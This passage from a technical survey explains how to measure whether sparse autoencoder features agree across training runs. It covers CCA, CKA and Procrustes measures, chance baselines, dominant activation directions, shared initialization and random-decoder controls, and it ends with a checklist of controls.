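Kornblith and colleagues note that PWCCA is not invariant to rotation, because the absolute values in its formula depend on the axes. This is a flaw when comparing blocks, whose axes are arbitrary. Suppose run B shares $h_1$ exactly and has nothing that correlates with $h_2$. If run A's two columns are $h_1 + 0.71\,h_2$ and $0.71\,h_2$, PWCCA is 0.41, but rotating run A's axes by 45 degrees raises it to 0.59. Squaring the inner products and the correlations removes the problem and gives 0.5 in both cases. Kornblith and colleagues show that this squared version is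 the share of run A's variance that a linear regression on run B's data explains. It has the same form as the directed score from the previous section.

Two other measures keep the size of each direction in the comparison. Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the centred data of the two runs, either codes or contributions. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, is

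$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X_A^\top X_B \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_A^\top X_A \rVert_F \, \lVert X_B^\top X_B \rVert_F}.$$

It is high if the pairs of inputs with large inner products in one run also have large inner products in the other. The orthogonal Procrustes distance asks how closely a rotation or reflection $R$ can bring one run's data to the other's. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, scale both matrices so that their squared entries sum to 1, which gives

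$$\min_R \lVert X_B - X_A R \rVert_F^2 = 2 - 2\,\lVert X_A^\top X_B \rVert_* .$$

The distance is 0 for identical data and 2 for completely unrelated data. The unsquared Procrustes distance also obeys the triangle inequality, which helps when linking matches across many runs. The 2021 paper *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* proves that the smallest distance over a family of alignments obeys this inequality if the alignments preserve distances, as Procrustes alignments do.

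CCA, CKA and the Procrustes distance differ mainly in how they weight pairs of principal axes. CKA multiplies each squared correlation by the variances of both axes. The Procrustes distance uses standard deviations, which shrink more slowly than variances from one axis to the next, and CCA uses no weights.

### A worked example with a weak axis

Suppose run A's code has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 1 and 0.01. In the first case, run B holds the same code whitened, meaning rescaled so that both variances are 1. CCA gives correlations of 1 and 1, because whitening is an invertible linear change. Linear CKA gives

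$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.01^2}\,\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.71 .$$

In the second case, run B has the same variances and strong coordinate as run A, but its weak coordinate is unrelated to run A's.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Run B whitened | Weak axis unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared canonical correlation | Any invertible linear change | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | The same, if the retained subspace does not change | 1.00 | 1.00 |
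| PWCCA, weights from run A | Uniform rescaling of run A; any invertible linear change of run B | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 is identical) | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | 0.45 | 0.02 |

SVCCA misses the disagreement in the second case because the strong coordinate holds 99.01% of the variance, just enough for the method to drop the weak one. CKA keeps the weak coordinate but gives it almost no weight.

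CCA gives the right answer in both cases if the claim is that both blocks carry the same information. Any linear classifier that works on one code can be rewritten to work on the whitened code, and a classifier that needs the weak coordinate would fail on run B in the second case. CKA or the Procrustes distance is the better choice if the claim is that the feature has the same shape in both runs, with the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart. Whitening can change that shape, for example by turning a long thin ellipse into a circle.

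But the comparison of shapes should use the blocks' contributions to the reconstruction, $D_g z_g$, rather than their codes, $z_g$. In a Vanilla or SASA block, the decoder can undo the whitening, so two blocks with quite different codes can make exactly the same contribution. The CKA of 0.71 would then reflect only how each run split that contribution between code and decoder. Grassmannian blocks avoid this because their decoder directions are orthonormal, so codes and contributions have the same inner products. When only the dictionary seed differs, the contributions lie in the same activation space, so one can measure their difference directly, without fitting a rotation. The Procrustes distance is more useful for comparing different networks, where some alignment is unavoidable.

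### How the measures perform on real networks

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in random seed, then matched each layer of one network to the most similar layer of another. The match was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, at most 15.1% with SVCCA, and 11.1% with PWCCA. With CCA, it was 10.6% using squared correlations and 1.4% without squaring. The gap was much smaller for transformers, the architecture of language models, where every measure did reasonably well and squared CCA was among the best.

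Ding and colleagues found that CKA can miss the loss of information that a classifier uses. They removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest, until the measured change was larger than the typical difference between networks trained from different seeds. With CKA, they had to remove 97% of the components, which lowered the accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on the layer from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). With the Procrustes distance, they had to remove about 85%, which left accuracy at 70%, and with PWCCA about 55%, which left it at 75%. However, PWCCA was too sensitive to differences between seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT network was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network.

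Ding and colleagues count this against PWCCA because they expect networks with different seeds to be similar. That assumption is reasonable for testing a measure, but choosing a measure because it fits the assumption and then using it to show that seeds agree would be circular. Their further tests avoid some of the circularity by checking whether larger distances go with larger differences in classifier accuracy, and the Procrustes distance did consistently well on these tests. All of these experiments compare whole layers with hundreds of dimensions, many of them probably noise. A block of width 4 has fewer directions to discount, so the poor results for CCA may not carry over.

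### Too few inputs

With few inputs, CCA finds agreement between unrelated data. Centring leaves $n - 1$ dimensions, and a random subspace with $q$ dimensions captures a share $q/(n-1)$ of any fixed vector's squared length on average. The expected mean squared correlation between two unrelated blocks is therefore about

$$\frac{q}{n-1},$$

where $q$ is the larger of the two dimensions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove a closely related result. For independent data with unit variance in every direction, the squared covariances between the two runs sum to $q_A q_B/(n-1)$ on average, and dividing by the smaller dimension gives the same formula.

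For two unrelated blocks of width 4, the expected score on 1,000 inputs is 0.004, which is negligible. For two unrelated sets of reconstructed GPT-2 activations, with 768 dimensions each, it is 0.77 on the same number of inputs. The problem is worse for the full codes of two SAEs with 32,768 latents. On 10,000 inputs, the columns of each code can span the entire centred space, and then every canonical correlation is exactly 1. Kornblith and colleagues prove that no measure that ignores all invertible linear changes can avoid this problem. Keeping the chance level below 0.01 takes about 100 inputs per dimension. SVCCA and PWCCA need more, because they average the correlations without squaring them, and a mean square of 0.01 allows a mean of up to 0.1.

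CKA in its usual form has a similar bias. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compared random matrices with 1,024 rows and up to 250,000 columns, and found that ordinary CKA was highly sensitive to the ratio of rows to columns. A debiased version correctly reported no similarity. It drops each input's inner product with itself, which is large in both runs whatever they have learned. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used debiased CKA on 25,000 inputs and found a value of at most 0.0005 after shuffling which inputs were paired with each other.

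The bias has affected published conclusions. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they grow. They used 1,024 image-caption pairs and models with up to eight times as many dimensions as inputs. Reporting the best of many layer pairs had also inflated the similarity scores. Across models, the correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after they corrected for both the bias and the selection of layer pairs.

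Subsampling latents to save computation causes an error in the other direction. According to an approximation in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), CKA corrected only for the number of inputs is too low when few units are sampled. If the data have an intrinsic dimensionality of 100, sampling 100 units from each run gives about half the true CKA. Comparing all the coordinates of a block avoids this error.

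### Inputs on which a block is silent

A block's code is zero on most tokens. Including these tokens can make agreement about *when* a feature is present look like agreement about its value. For example, suppose two one-dimensional features fire on the same 1% of tokens, with values that vary independently around a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0 on the tokens where they fire, but 0.99 across all tokens.

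Using only the tokens on which both blocks fire hides the opposite problem. If run B's weekday block fires only on Saturday and Sunday, it may agree perfectly with run A's block on those two days while missing the other five. It is therefore better to report two results:

1. The firing agreement, which is the number of tokens on which both blocks fire divided by the number on which at least one does. This is called the intersection over union (IoU).
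2. The canonical correlations on the tokens where both fire, with the means taken over those tokens, and the number of such tokens.

The $n$ in the chance formula is the number of useful inputs, meaning those on which the blocks fire. If both blocks fire on the same one in 10,000 tokens, a million tokens supply only 100 useful inputs, and two unrelated blocks of width 4 would score 0.04 by chance. The effective number of inputs is even smaller because tokens from the same document are not fully independent.

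A single score on all tokens where at least one block fires mixes how often the blocks fire together with how well their codes agree when they do. Suppose run B fires on 70% of run A's tokens with exactly the same code, and the code averages zero on both sets of tokens. The IoU is then 0.7, the correlation on shared tokens is 1, and the correlation on the union is 0.84. Two blocks that always fire together but with somewhat different values could also have a correlation of 0.84 on the union.

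### A stable dictionary does not fix the codes

Two runs that learn the same decoder directions can still describe the same activation differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They construct a dictionary for which any continuous encoder with at most $k$ active latents has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well. If the first encoder uses a certain plane, the two activate different latents on some inputs.

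The construction puts two pairs of directions in that plane. With one choice of its free parameter, the first pair is $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the second is $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$. The point $(1, 1)$ is the sum of the first pair and also 0.75 times the sum of the second. Each description uses two latents, and they share none. An encoder can use either pair to represent the whole plane if codes can be negative, but with nonnegative codes the second pair covers only the points between its two directions.

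The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, not that SAEs learn them. But the example has the same structure as a tiled feature, so the problem should arise wherever several latents share a plane. The two encoders agree at the level of the subspace, even though the IoU of their active latents is 0. Their contributions are identical, and the canonical correlations between their codes are 1 because an invertible matrix turns one pair's codes into the other's.

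To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues start from a condition in the theory of compressed sensing, the restricted isometry property. For some $\delta$ below 1, every code $z$ with at most a given number of active latents must satisfy

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert D z \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 .$$

Decoding then roughly preserves length, which requires small sets of decoder directions to be close to orthogonal. Checking every set is infeasible, since there are about $10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 active latents from 4,096. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the inequality only for latents active on at least one of two inputs drawn from the data. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property.

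Their second theorem says that two SAEs that both satisfy this condition have nearly the same directions and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign, if their reconstruction errors are small enough. The proof works with subspaces before it gets to single directions:

1. The latents active on one input span a $k$-dimensional subspace. The condition keeps the subspaces for different sets of latents apart, with a minimum principal angle between the parts they do not share.
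2. If both SAEs reconstruct enough varied inputs from such a subspace, it must nearly coincide with one of the other SAE's subspaces.
3. Two subspaces that have exactly one latent in common intersect in that latent's line. The matching subspaces in the other SAE must also intersect in one line, which identifies the partner.

The third step requires that, for each latent, some pair of observed sets share only that latent. The directions in a block always fire together, so no intersection isolates one of them, and the argument can determine at most the block's span.

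After the paper was accepted, the authors used GPT-6 Astra to help check the proof in the proof language Lean and found that one assumption, about how varied the codes must be, was too weak. They replaced it and repaired the proof. The Lean version covers the matching argument, but the step that derives its conditions from the new assumption has only a written proof.

The theorem does not cover SAEs trained on real models. In 768 dimensions, 80 random directions satisfy the inequality with $\delta$ of about 0.75. For activations of length 1 and 40 active latents, the theorem would then require reconstruction errors below about 0.002. In the paper's experiments on Pythia-160M, the errors were around 0.4.

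### Dictionary and code agreement in practice

Nelson and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement for SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, and different dictionary seeds. They compared four versions:

- TopK, the usual baseline, allows only positive codes.
- AbsTopK keeps the 40 largest entries by absolute value, so that codes can be negative.
- iSAE adds a penalty that pushes decoder directions used together towards orthogonality.
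- iSAE-ME also replaces the one-pass encoder with one that refines its code over five steps.

Each cell of the table gives three numbers. The first is PW-MCC, the mean absolute cosine between matched decoder directions. The second is the IoU of the active latents on an input. The third is the distance between the matched codes divided by the average length of a code, so lower is better.

| Version | Synthetic, random directions | Synthetic, clustered directions | Pythia-160M, layer 12 | DINOv2 |
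|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 / 0.88 | 0.63 / 0.15 / 0.84 | 0.81 / 0.40 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.52 / 0.44 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 / 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.80 / 0.39 / 0.64 | 0.87 / 0.63 / 0.21 | 0.86 / 0.52 / 0.42 |
| iSAE | 0.93 / 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.53 / 0.26 | 0.85 / 0.59 / 0.37 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.02 | 0.93 / 0.87 / 0.22 | 0.80 / 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.81 / 0.36 / 0.45 |

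The ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia has a dictionary score of 0.81 but an IoU of 0.40, so only about 23 of the 40 latents active on a typical token have their partner active in the other run. With AbsTopK, about 31 do. The two versions would look nearly equally stable if judged by dictionary score alone.

On the synthetic data with random directions, the encoder causes the low agreement between codes. AbsTopK's dictionaries agree at 0.94, but its codes have an IoU of only 0.49. Replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method that solves for the codes by adding latents one at a time, raised the IoU to 0.91. The five-step encoder achieved almost perfect agreement without this solver. TopK's poor results here are partly due to the data, because the true codes were often negative and TopK needs two opposite latents to represent one such direction.

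On real activations from Pythia, by contrast, the solver produced less consistent codes than AbsTopK's own encoder, with an IoU of 0.40 compared with 0.63. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions on both real models, but also the lowest dictionary score and IoU. Better reconstruction therefore did not improve agreement at these error levels. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem lies in optimisation.

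On Pythia, the orthogonality penalty reduced the average squared deviation from orthogonality from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.103 expected from random directions. This made the solver's codes more consistent, raising their IoU from 0.40 to 0.47, but lowered the IoU of the encoder's codes from 0.63 to 0.53. On DINOv2, both IoUs rose.

The two code measures can also rank versions differently. On Pythia, iSAE-ME has a slightly lower IoU than TopK but a much smaller code error (0.30 compared with 0.49), probably because its runs disagree mostly about weakly active latents, which count as much as strong ones in the IoU but add little to the code error. The IoU is the relevant measure for claims about which latents are present, while the code error is relevant to claims about how much each one contributes.

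Like other one-to-one comparisons, these figures can count it as disagreement when the latents from two runs divide the same plane differently. Comparing the summed contributions of groups of latents would show how much of the disagreement comes from this.

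## Baselines and controls: how much agreement appears without a shared feature

An overlap score of 0.5 between two runs can be strong evidence that they share a feature or no evidence at all, depending on the score that unrelated runs would get. That baseline can be high for large subspaces. Runs can also agree because they started from the same weights, or seem to disagree because one very large direction dominates the comparison.

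### The expected overlap of unrelated subspaces

Suppose run A's feature fills a $p$-dimensional subspace and run B's a $q$-dimensional one, with $p \leq q$. If the two have nothing to do with each other, we can treat run B's subspace as uniformly random in the $d$-dimensional activation space. The sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles is

$$\lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(P_U P_V),$$

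where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A uniformly random subspace favours no direction, so the average of $P_V$ must be a multiple of the identity matrix. The trace of $P_V$ is always $q$, which makes that average $(q/d)\,I$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(P_U P_V) = \frac{q}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(P_U) = \frac{pq}{d}.$$

Dividing by the smaller dimension gives the expected overlap score:

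$$\frac{\max(p, q)}{d}.$$

Two random 3-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space have an expected overlap of 0.004. For two random 400-dimensional subspaces, the expected overlap is 0.52. The larger subspaces must share at least 32 dimensions, because 400 + 400 exceeds 768 by 32. An overlap of 0.5 would therefore be far above chance for the 3-dimensional pair but slightly below chance for the 400-dimensional pair.

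Random overlaps also vary very little around these averages. For the 400-dimensional pair, the standard deviation is about 0.001, so a score of 0.53 would be ten standard deviations above chance and still mean almost nothing. It helps to rescale the score so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

On this scale, 0.53 becomes 0.02.

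### Taking the best of many candidates

The formula applies to a pair of subspaces chosen in advance, but matching picks the best of many candidates. The best overlap between a random 3-dimensional block and 8,192 other random 3-dimensional blocks in 768 dimensions is about 0.015, nearly four times the average. Similarly, two random directions have an average cosine of 0, but the best of 32,768 candidates reaches about 0.15. The best cosine scales roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln n / d}$, so it depends only weakly on the number of candidates $n$ and more strongly on the dimension $d$.

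A best cosine of 0.15 is far below the usual threshold of 0.7, so chance alignment between random directions cannot explain matches above the threshold in a space this large. Chance agreement matters more for mean scores and in small networks. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derived the expected best cosine for random dictionaries, which matched simulations to within 0.03%. In a transformer with 128-dimensional activations, trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds still agreed no better than random ones. Agreement then rose over more than 1,000 epochs to a mean best cosine of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random value.

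Multiples of the random value are hard to compare between models because the random value itself differs. It is about 0.30 in the 128-dimensional model and only about 0.1 in Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions. Liu reports 4.3 to 4.7 times random on Pythia-410M, compared with 2.44 in the 128-dimensional model, but the larger multiple corresponds to a cosine of only roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

The most reliable remedy is to run the whole matching procedure several times on random dictionaries with the same number of blocks and the same widths. The resulting baseline includes the effect of every choice in the procedure, even those with no formula, such as keeping the best of several variance thresholds. Each score needs its own baseline, because best-partner matching, one-to-one matching and absolute cosines give different values on random data. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder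 Decoder Reproducibility* (ICML 2026) follows this rule for every stability score. In its experiments with limited computing power and SAEs trained on a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in the latents' activations and effects lagged behind.

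### When activations fill only a few directions

Random dictionaries usually consist of isotropic directions, drawn evenly from the whole space. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an SAE's decoder directions are unlikely to lie where the data hardly vary. Suppose the variance is spread evenly over 50 of the 768 dimensions, and the features from both runs lie there. Two unrelated 3-dimensional subspaces then have an expected overlap of 3/50, or 0.06, instead of the 0.004 expected across all 768 dimensions. An isotropic baseline is too lenient because this difference would count as evidence of a shared feature.

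For uneven variances, let $\lambda_i$ be the share of the variance along principal component $i$. The effective number of dimensions is then about $1/\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, and using it in place of $d$ gives a rough baseline for small subspaces. There are at least three ways to build a more exact one:

- Draw random directions from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activations, then scale them to length one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, build some of their random decoders in this way, with the covariance estimated from 100,000 tokens.
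- Take one run's actual dictionary, write it in principal-component coordinates, and flip the sign of each coordinate at random, using the same flips for every latent. The angles within the dictionary and its alignment with each component stay the same, but any finer relation to the other run disappears.
- Train a new SAE on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations. Li did this for vision models. It costs a full training run, but it includes whatever the training procedure itself does to data with that covariance.

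A block that spans exactly the three largest principal components would match itself perfectly after the sign flips. A perfect match is the right baseline for such a block, because principal component analysis would have found the same subspace without sparse features.

Matching the covariance gives a misleading baseline if one direction holds nearly all the variance. In the middle layer of GPT-2, the first principal component holds 97%. Two directions drawn with that covariance typically have an absolute cosine above 0.9, so almost any real agreement would look like chance. Real decoder directions are much less aligned with that component, and only about 2% of GPT-2 latents have a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with it. Such a direction can also distort the comparison itself, so it is better to remove it before building the baseline.

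### One dominant direction, rebuilt differently in each run

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten language models. They ranked the latents by importance, meaning how much worse the model predicts text when one latent's activation is set to zero. In GPT-2, the most important latents recurred less often across runs than latents chosen at random. An average of 47 of the top 50 had no partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

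The cause is the first principal component, which the massive activations described earlier make enormous. A single latent pointing along it could reconstruct it, but so could several latents that point mostly elsewhere and cancel each other's errors. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. Run A could use the two latents

$$\cos 75^\circ\, v + \sin 75^\circ\, u, \qquad \cos 75^\circ\, v - \sin 75^\circ\, u .$$

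When run A's two features are added in equal amounts, their $u$ parts cancel and only $v$ remains. Run B could reconstruct $v$ the same way, replacing $u$ with a direction $u'$ at right angles to both $v$ and $u$. Both reconstructions are exact, but the cosine between any feature from run A and any feature from run B is only 0.07.

This also explains why these latents rank so high. If the signal along $v$ has length 1, removing both latents leaves a squared error of 1. Removing only one leaves 3.7, because the other latent's $u$ part no longer cancels. Each latent therefore looks more important when removed alone than the two do when removed together.

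TopK allows this arrangement because it limits the number of active latents but not their size. The two coefficients sum to 3.9, whereas a single latent pointing along $v$ would need a coefficient of only 1. An L1 penalty should therefore favour the single latent, and Delisle and Tan confirmed that it makes the important latents more reproducible. On GPT-2, adding the penalty to the TopK loss raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and the reconstruction error outside the dominant component changed by less than 1%. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored between 95% and 100% on all eight models tested. They also agreed more across the whole dictionary (78% compared with 47% for TopK on GPT-2), which supports Paulo and Belrose against Song and colleagues.

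Latents that tile the dominant direction make up about 1% of the active dictionary (38 to 106 per model), and at most 2.6% of them recur. Latents with almost no alignment to the dominant direction recur at the dictionary's normal rate, and the few that point almost exactly along it recur in every run.

#### What a subspace comparison finds

Two runs that tile the same plane with different latents agree fully when their subspaces are compared, but these latents do not. In the two-latent example, run A spans $v$ and $u$, and run B spans $v$ and $u'$. The spans share a line, but each also contains a direction that the other run doesn't use, so the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees and the overlap is 0.5.

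Delisle and Tan measured this on real SAEs. They selected all latents whose squared cosine with the dominant component was more than five times the median, and compared the spans of these clusters between runs. The last column below gives the values after the rescaling from the start of this section.

| Model | Dimension of the cluster's span | Overlap score | Isotropic chance | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
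| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 713 | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |

After rescaling, agreement is about equal for GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, and it is not high for either. The raw scores alone would make GPT-2's subspace seem by far the most reproducible. As a multiple of chance, agreement is much higher for Pythia-6.9B, at nine times chance compared with 1.15 times for GPT-2.

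Even the rescaled figures may be too high, because the baseline is isotropic and the covariance alone could produce some of the excess. The rule used to select the GPT-2 cluster is also crude. It would select about 13% of random directions, and it selected 15% of GPT-2's active latents, so most of the 455 latents in the cluster probably have little to do with the dominant component.

Summing the latents' contributions gives a better test for cancellation. Delisle and Tan added up the squared lengths of the individual contributions outside the dominant direction, then divided by the squared length of the combined contribution. The ratio was about 1 for random sets of latents. For the clusters, it ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Nearly everything outside the dominant direction cancels in the Qwen cluster.

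#### Removing the direction

Delisle and Tan's correction, which they call bypass, subtracts the dominant component from the activations, trains the SAE on the remainder, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In GPT-2, it rose from 5.5% to 73%. Reconstruction outside the dominant component also improved in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%.

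For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude latents whose squared cosine with the dominant component is at least 0.01 from the ranking. This removed less than 4% of the active latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred. In a steering test on Pythia-1.4B, editing five latents from the original top 50 never switched the verb between singular and plural as intended, while editing five from the corrected list did so in 32% of cases. The matching latents from other seeds worked equally well.

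In crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct two sets of activations at once, removing the dominant component from each set raised top-50 agreement from 2–4% to 83–93%. To check whether removing any direction would have the same effect, a control removed a random direction instead, and agreement stayed at 1–3%.

The correction changes which latents look important much more than it changes the dictionary as a whole. Across all GPT-2 latents, 46.6% recurred before the correction and 44.3% after, so dominant directions don't explain most of the disagreement between runs. In the vision model DINOv2, overall agreement fell more, from 29% to 17%, which may mean that some latents had matched only because they shared part of the dominant direction.

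The GPT-2 result also depends heavily on the first token of each text, where the massive activations mainly occur. When Delisle and Tan excluded prediction losses at that position from the ranking, 70% of the top 50 recurred without any change to the SAE. This would not fix every model, because in Qwen-2.5-7B the dominant component still holds 99.7% of the variance without the first position. The two Gemma-2 models, where it holds 70% to 78%, did not have the problem.

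### Runs that start in the same place

A shared starting point can make runs agree even if the data do little to determine the result. Paulo and Belrose raised this concern about the Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from one seed. The same concern applies to archetypal SAEs, a method designed to make dictionaries stable.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *Archetypal SAEs* that ordinary SAEs on vision models often had a mean matched cosine of only 0.4 to 0.5 between runs. To improve stability, they required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A full dataset is too large for this, so they used the activations' k-means cluster centres $C$ instead. The dictionary is $D = WC$, where each row of $W$ holds one latent's weights. A relaxed version lets each direction move a small distance from its average. They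 reported much better stability and a reconstruction error close to that of ordinary SAEs.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability comes from how the decoder is initialized. The runs share the same cluster centres, and $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so every run starts training with the same decoder. Ordinary SAEs start from different random decoders, so the comparison is unfair. They tested this by giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same k-means start. The table shows one minus the mean matched cosine between runs, so lower values mean more agreement.

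| SAE and starting decoder | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared k-means | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared k-means | 0.068 | 0.112 |

With the same initialization, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. In a separate experiment on Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random initializations and tracked the distance from each latent to its best match. After 50 million tokens, the average distance fell from 0.88 to 0.35, while ordinary SAEs reached 0.17. They call this convergence from different initializations stabilization, and argue that only stabilization shows that the data determine the dictionary.

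This is convincing evidence that the original comparison did not isolate the effect of the archetypal constraint, but weaker evidence that the constraint does nothing useful. The experiments cover only images of rabbits and one layer of one language model, without a search over settings, and random weights may be an unusually bad start for an archetypal SAE. A fairer test would give each run its own k-means centres, computed from a different sample of activations. Brzozowski and Chung also propose a competing method for making SAEs stable, in *Aligned Training* (2026).

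A fixed initialization may still be useful in practice, since it gives different researchers nearly the same dictionary. But the agreement between their dictionaries is then not evidence that the network contains those features.

Brzozowski and Chung identify the average activation as another source of false agreement. If the activations lie far from the origin, all the cluster centres point in broadly the same direction. The mean cosine between different centres was 0.36 in Pythia-160M and 0.30 in DINOv2, and it fell to about zero after they subtracted the average activation. Fel, Lubana and colleagues describe standardizing the activations, which would avoid the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. A nonzero average activation can also inflate subspace scores. If two otherwise orthogonal planes both contain its direction, their overlap is 0.5.

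### Dictionaries with random directions

A random dictionary gives a baseline for decoder geometry, but it has no encoder, so it cannot give one for codes or interventions. A frozen-decoder SAE can, because its encoder is trained to use decoder directions that stay fixed at their random initial values.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs of this kind and two variants on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One variant trains each decoder direction but keeps its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The other freezes the encoder directions and trains the decoder. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on standard tests: 0.87 versus 0.90 for how well descriptions of the latents predict their activity, 0.69 versus 0.72 for detecting concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

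Good benchmark scores therefore cannot replace measuring agreement between runs. Two frozen-decoder SAEs with different seeds agree only at chance level, however well they score. If they use the same seed, their decoders agree perfectly, even though neither has learned any directions from the data.

Reconstruction quality can't replace a measure of agreement. Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most frequent ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

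Li's ablation test shows how to use random decoders as a control when comparing runs. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed the test, but none passed when Li matched latents from trained SAEs with latents from SAEs whose decoders had stayed random. None passed when Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches among the latents, either. This second result is particularly useful because the shuffled partners are trained latents, whereas the random-decoder SAEs differ from the trained ones in other ways. On layer 6 of DINOv2, the random-decoder SAEs used 1,177 active latents per token, compared with 552 for the trained SAEs, and still left more of the variance unexplained.

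Li also checked the test on altered copies of each SAE. In one copy, Li reordered and rescaled the latents without changing what they contribute, so every pair had to pass. In another, Li kept the decoder directions but shuffled the encoder directions among the latents. Every matched pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed, so even perfect decoder agreement does not show that two latents do the same thing.

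### Pairs of runs are not independent samples

Five runs give ten pairs, but the ten scores provide less information than ten independent measurements would. Each run appears in four pairs, so one unusual run affects four of the ten scores. The null-calibrated study therefore treats scores from pairs of seeds as dependent.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. With $m$ runs there are $N = m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair has a run in common with $2(m-2)$ others. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single score and $\rho$ the correlation between two scores that have a run in common. Then the variance of the average score is

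$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(1 + 2(m-2)\rho\big).$$

The correlation can be as high as 0.5, which happens when each run adds its own fixed amount to every score it takes part in. The variance is then $2\sigma^2/m$, the same as for $m/2$ independent scores. The ten pairs from five runs would be equivalent to only 2.5 independent scores, and the usual standard error would be half as large as it should be. In the same worst case, the 4,560 pairs from the 96 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues would be equivalent to 48 independent scores.

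Comparing one reference run with all the others is riskier still, because every score then depends on that run. Delisle and Tan's main figures use this design. For Llama-3.1-8B, top-50 agreement was 39.5% between one seed and the other four, and 45.7% across all pairs of the five seeds.

To estimate the uncertainty in average agreement, one can resample whole runs instead of pairs. One draws $m$ runs at random with replacement, recomputes the average over their pairs, and repeats this many times, leaving out pairs that match a run with itself because they agree perfectly. In a replication with ten GPT-2 seeds, Delisle and Tan resampled both the seeds and the texts used for ranking. Their 95% interval for top-50 agreement was 5.0% to 8.1% for ordinary SAEs and 58.8% to 69.1% after bypass, so chance variation between seeds cannot explain the difference.

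A large number of latents does not make up for a small number of runs, because the latents within one SAE share its training history. Li's 2,560 matched pairs per setting come from 640 latents in only five SAEs.

### A checklist of controls

1. Give every run its own starting weights, including any k-means centres, and report the agreement before training as well as after it.
2. Subtract the average activation and check how much variance the largest principal component holds. If it dominates, repeat the comparison without it, and also with a random direction removed instead.
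3. Compare one run with a copy of itself in which the blocks are in a different order and have rotated axes. A subspace score should be exactly 1.
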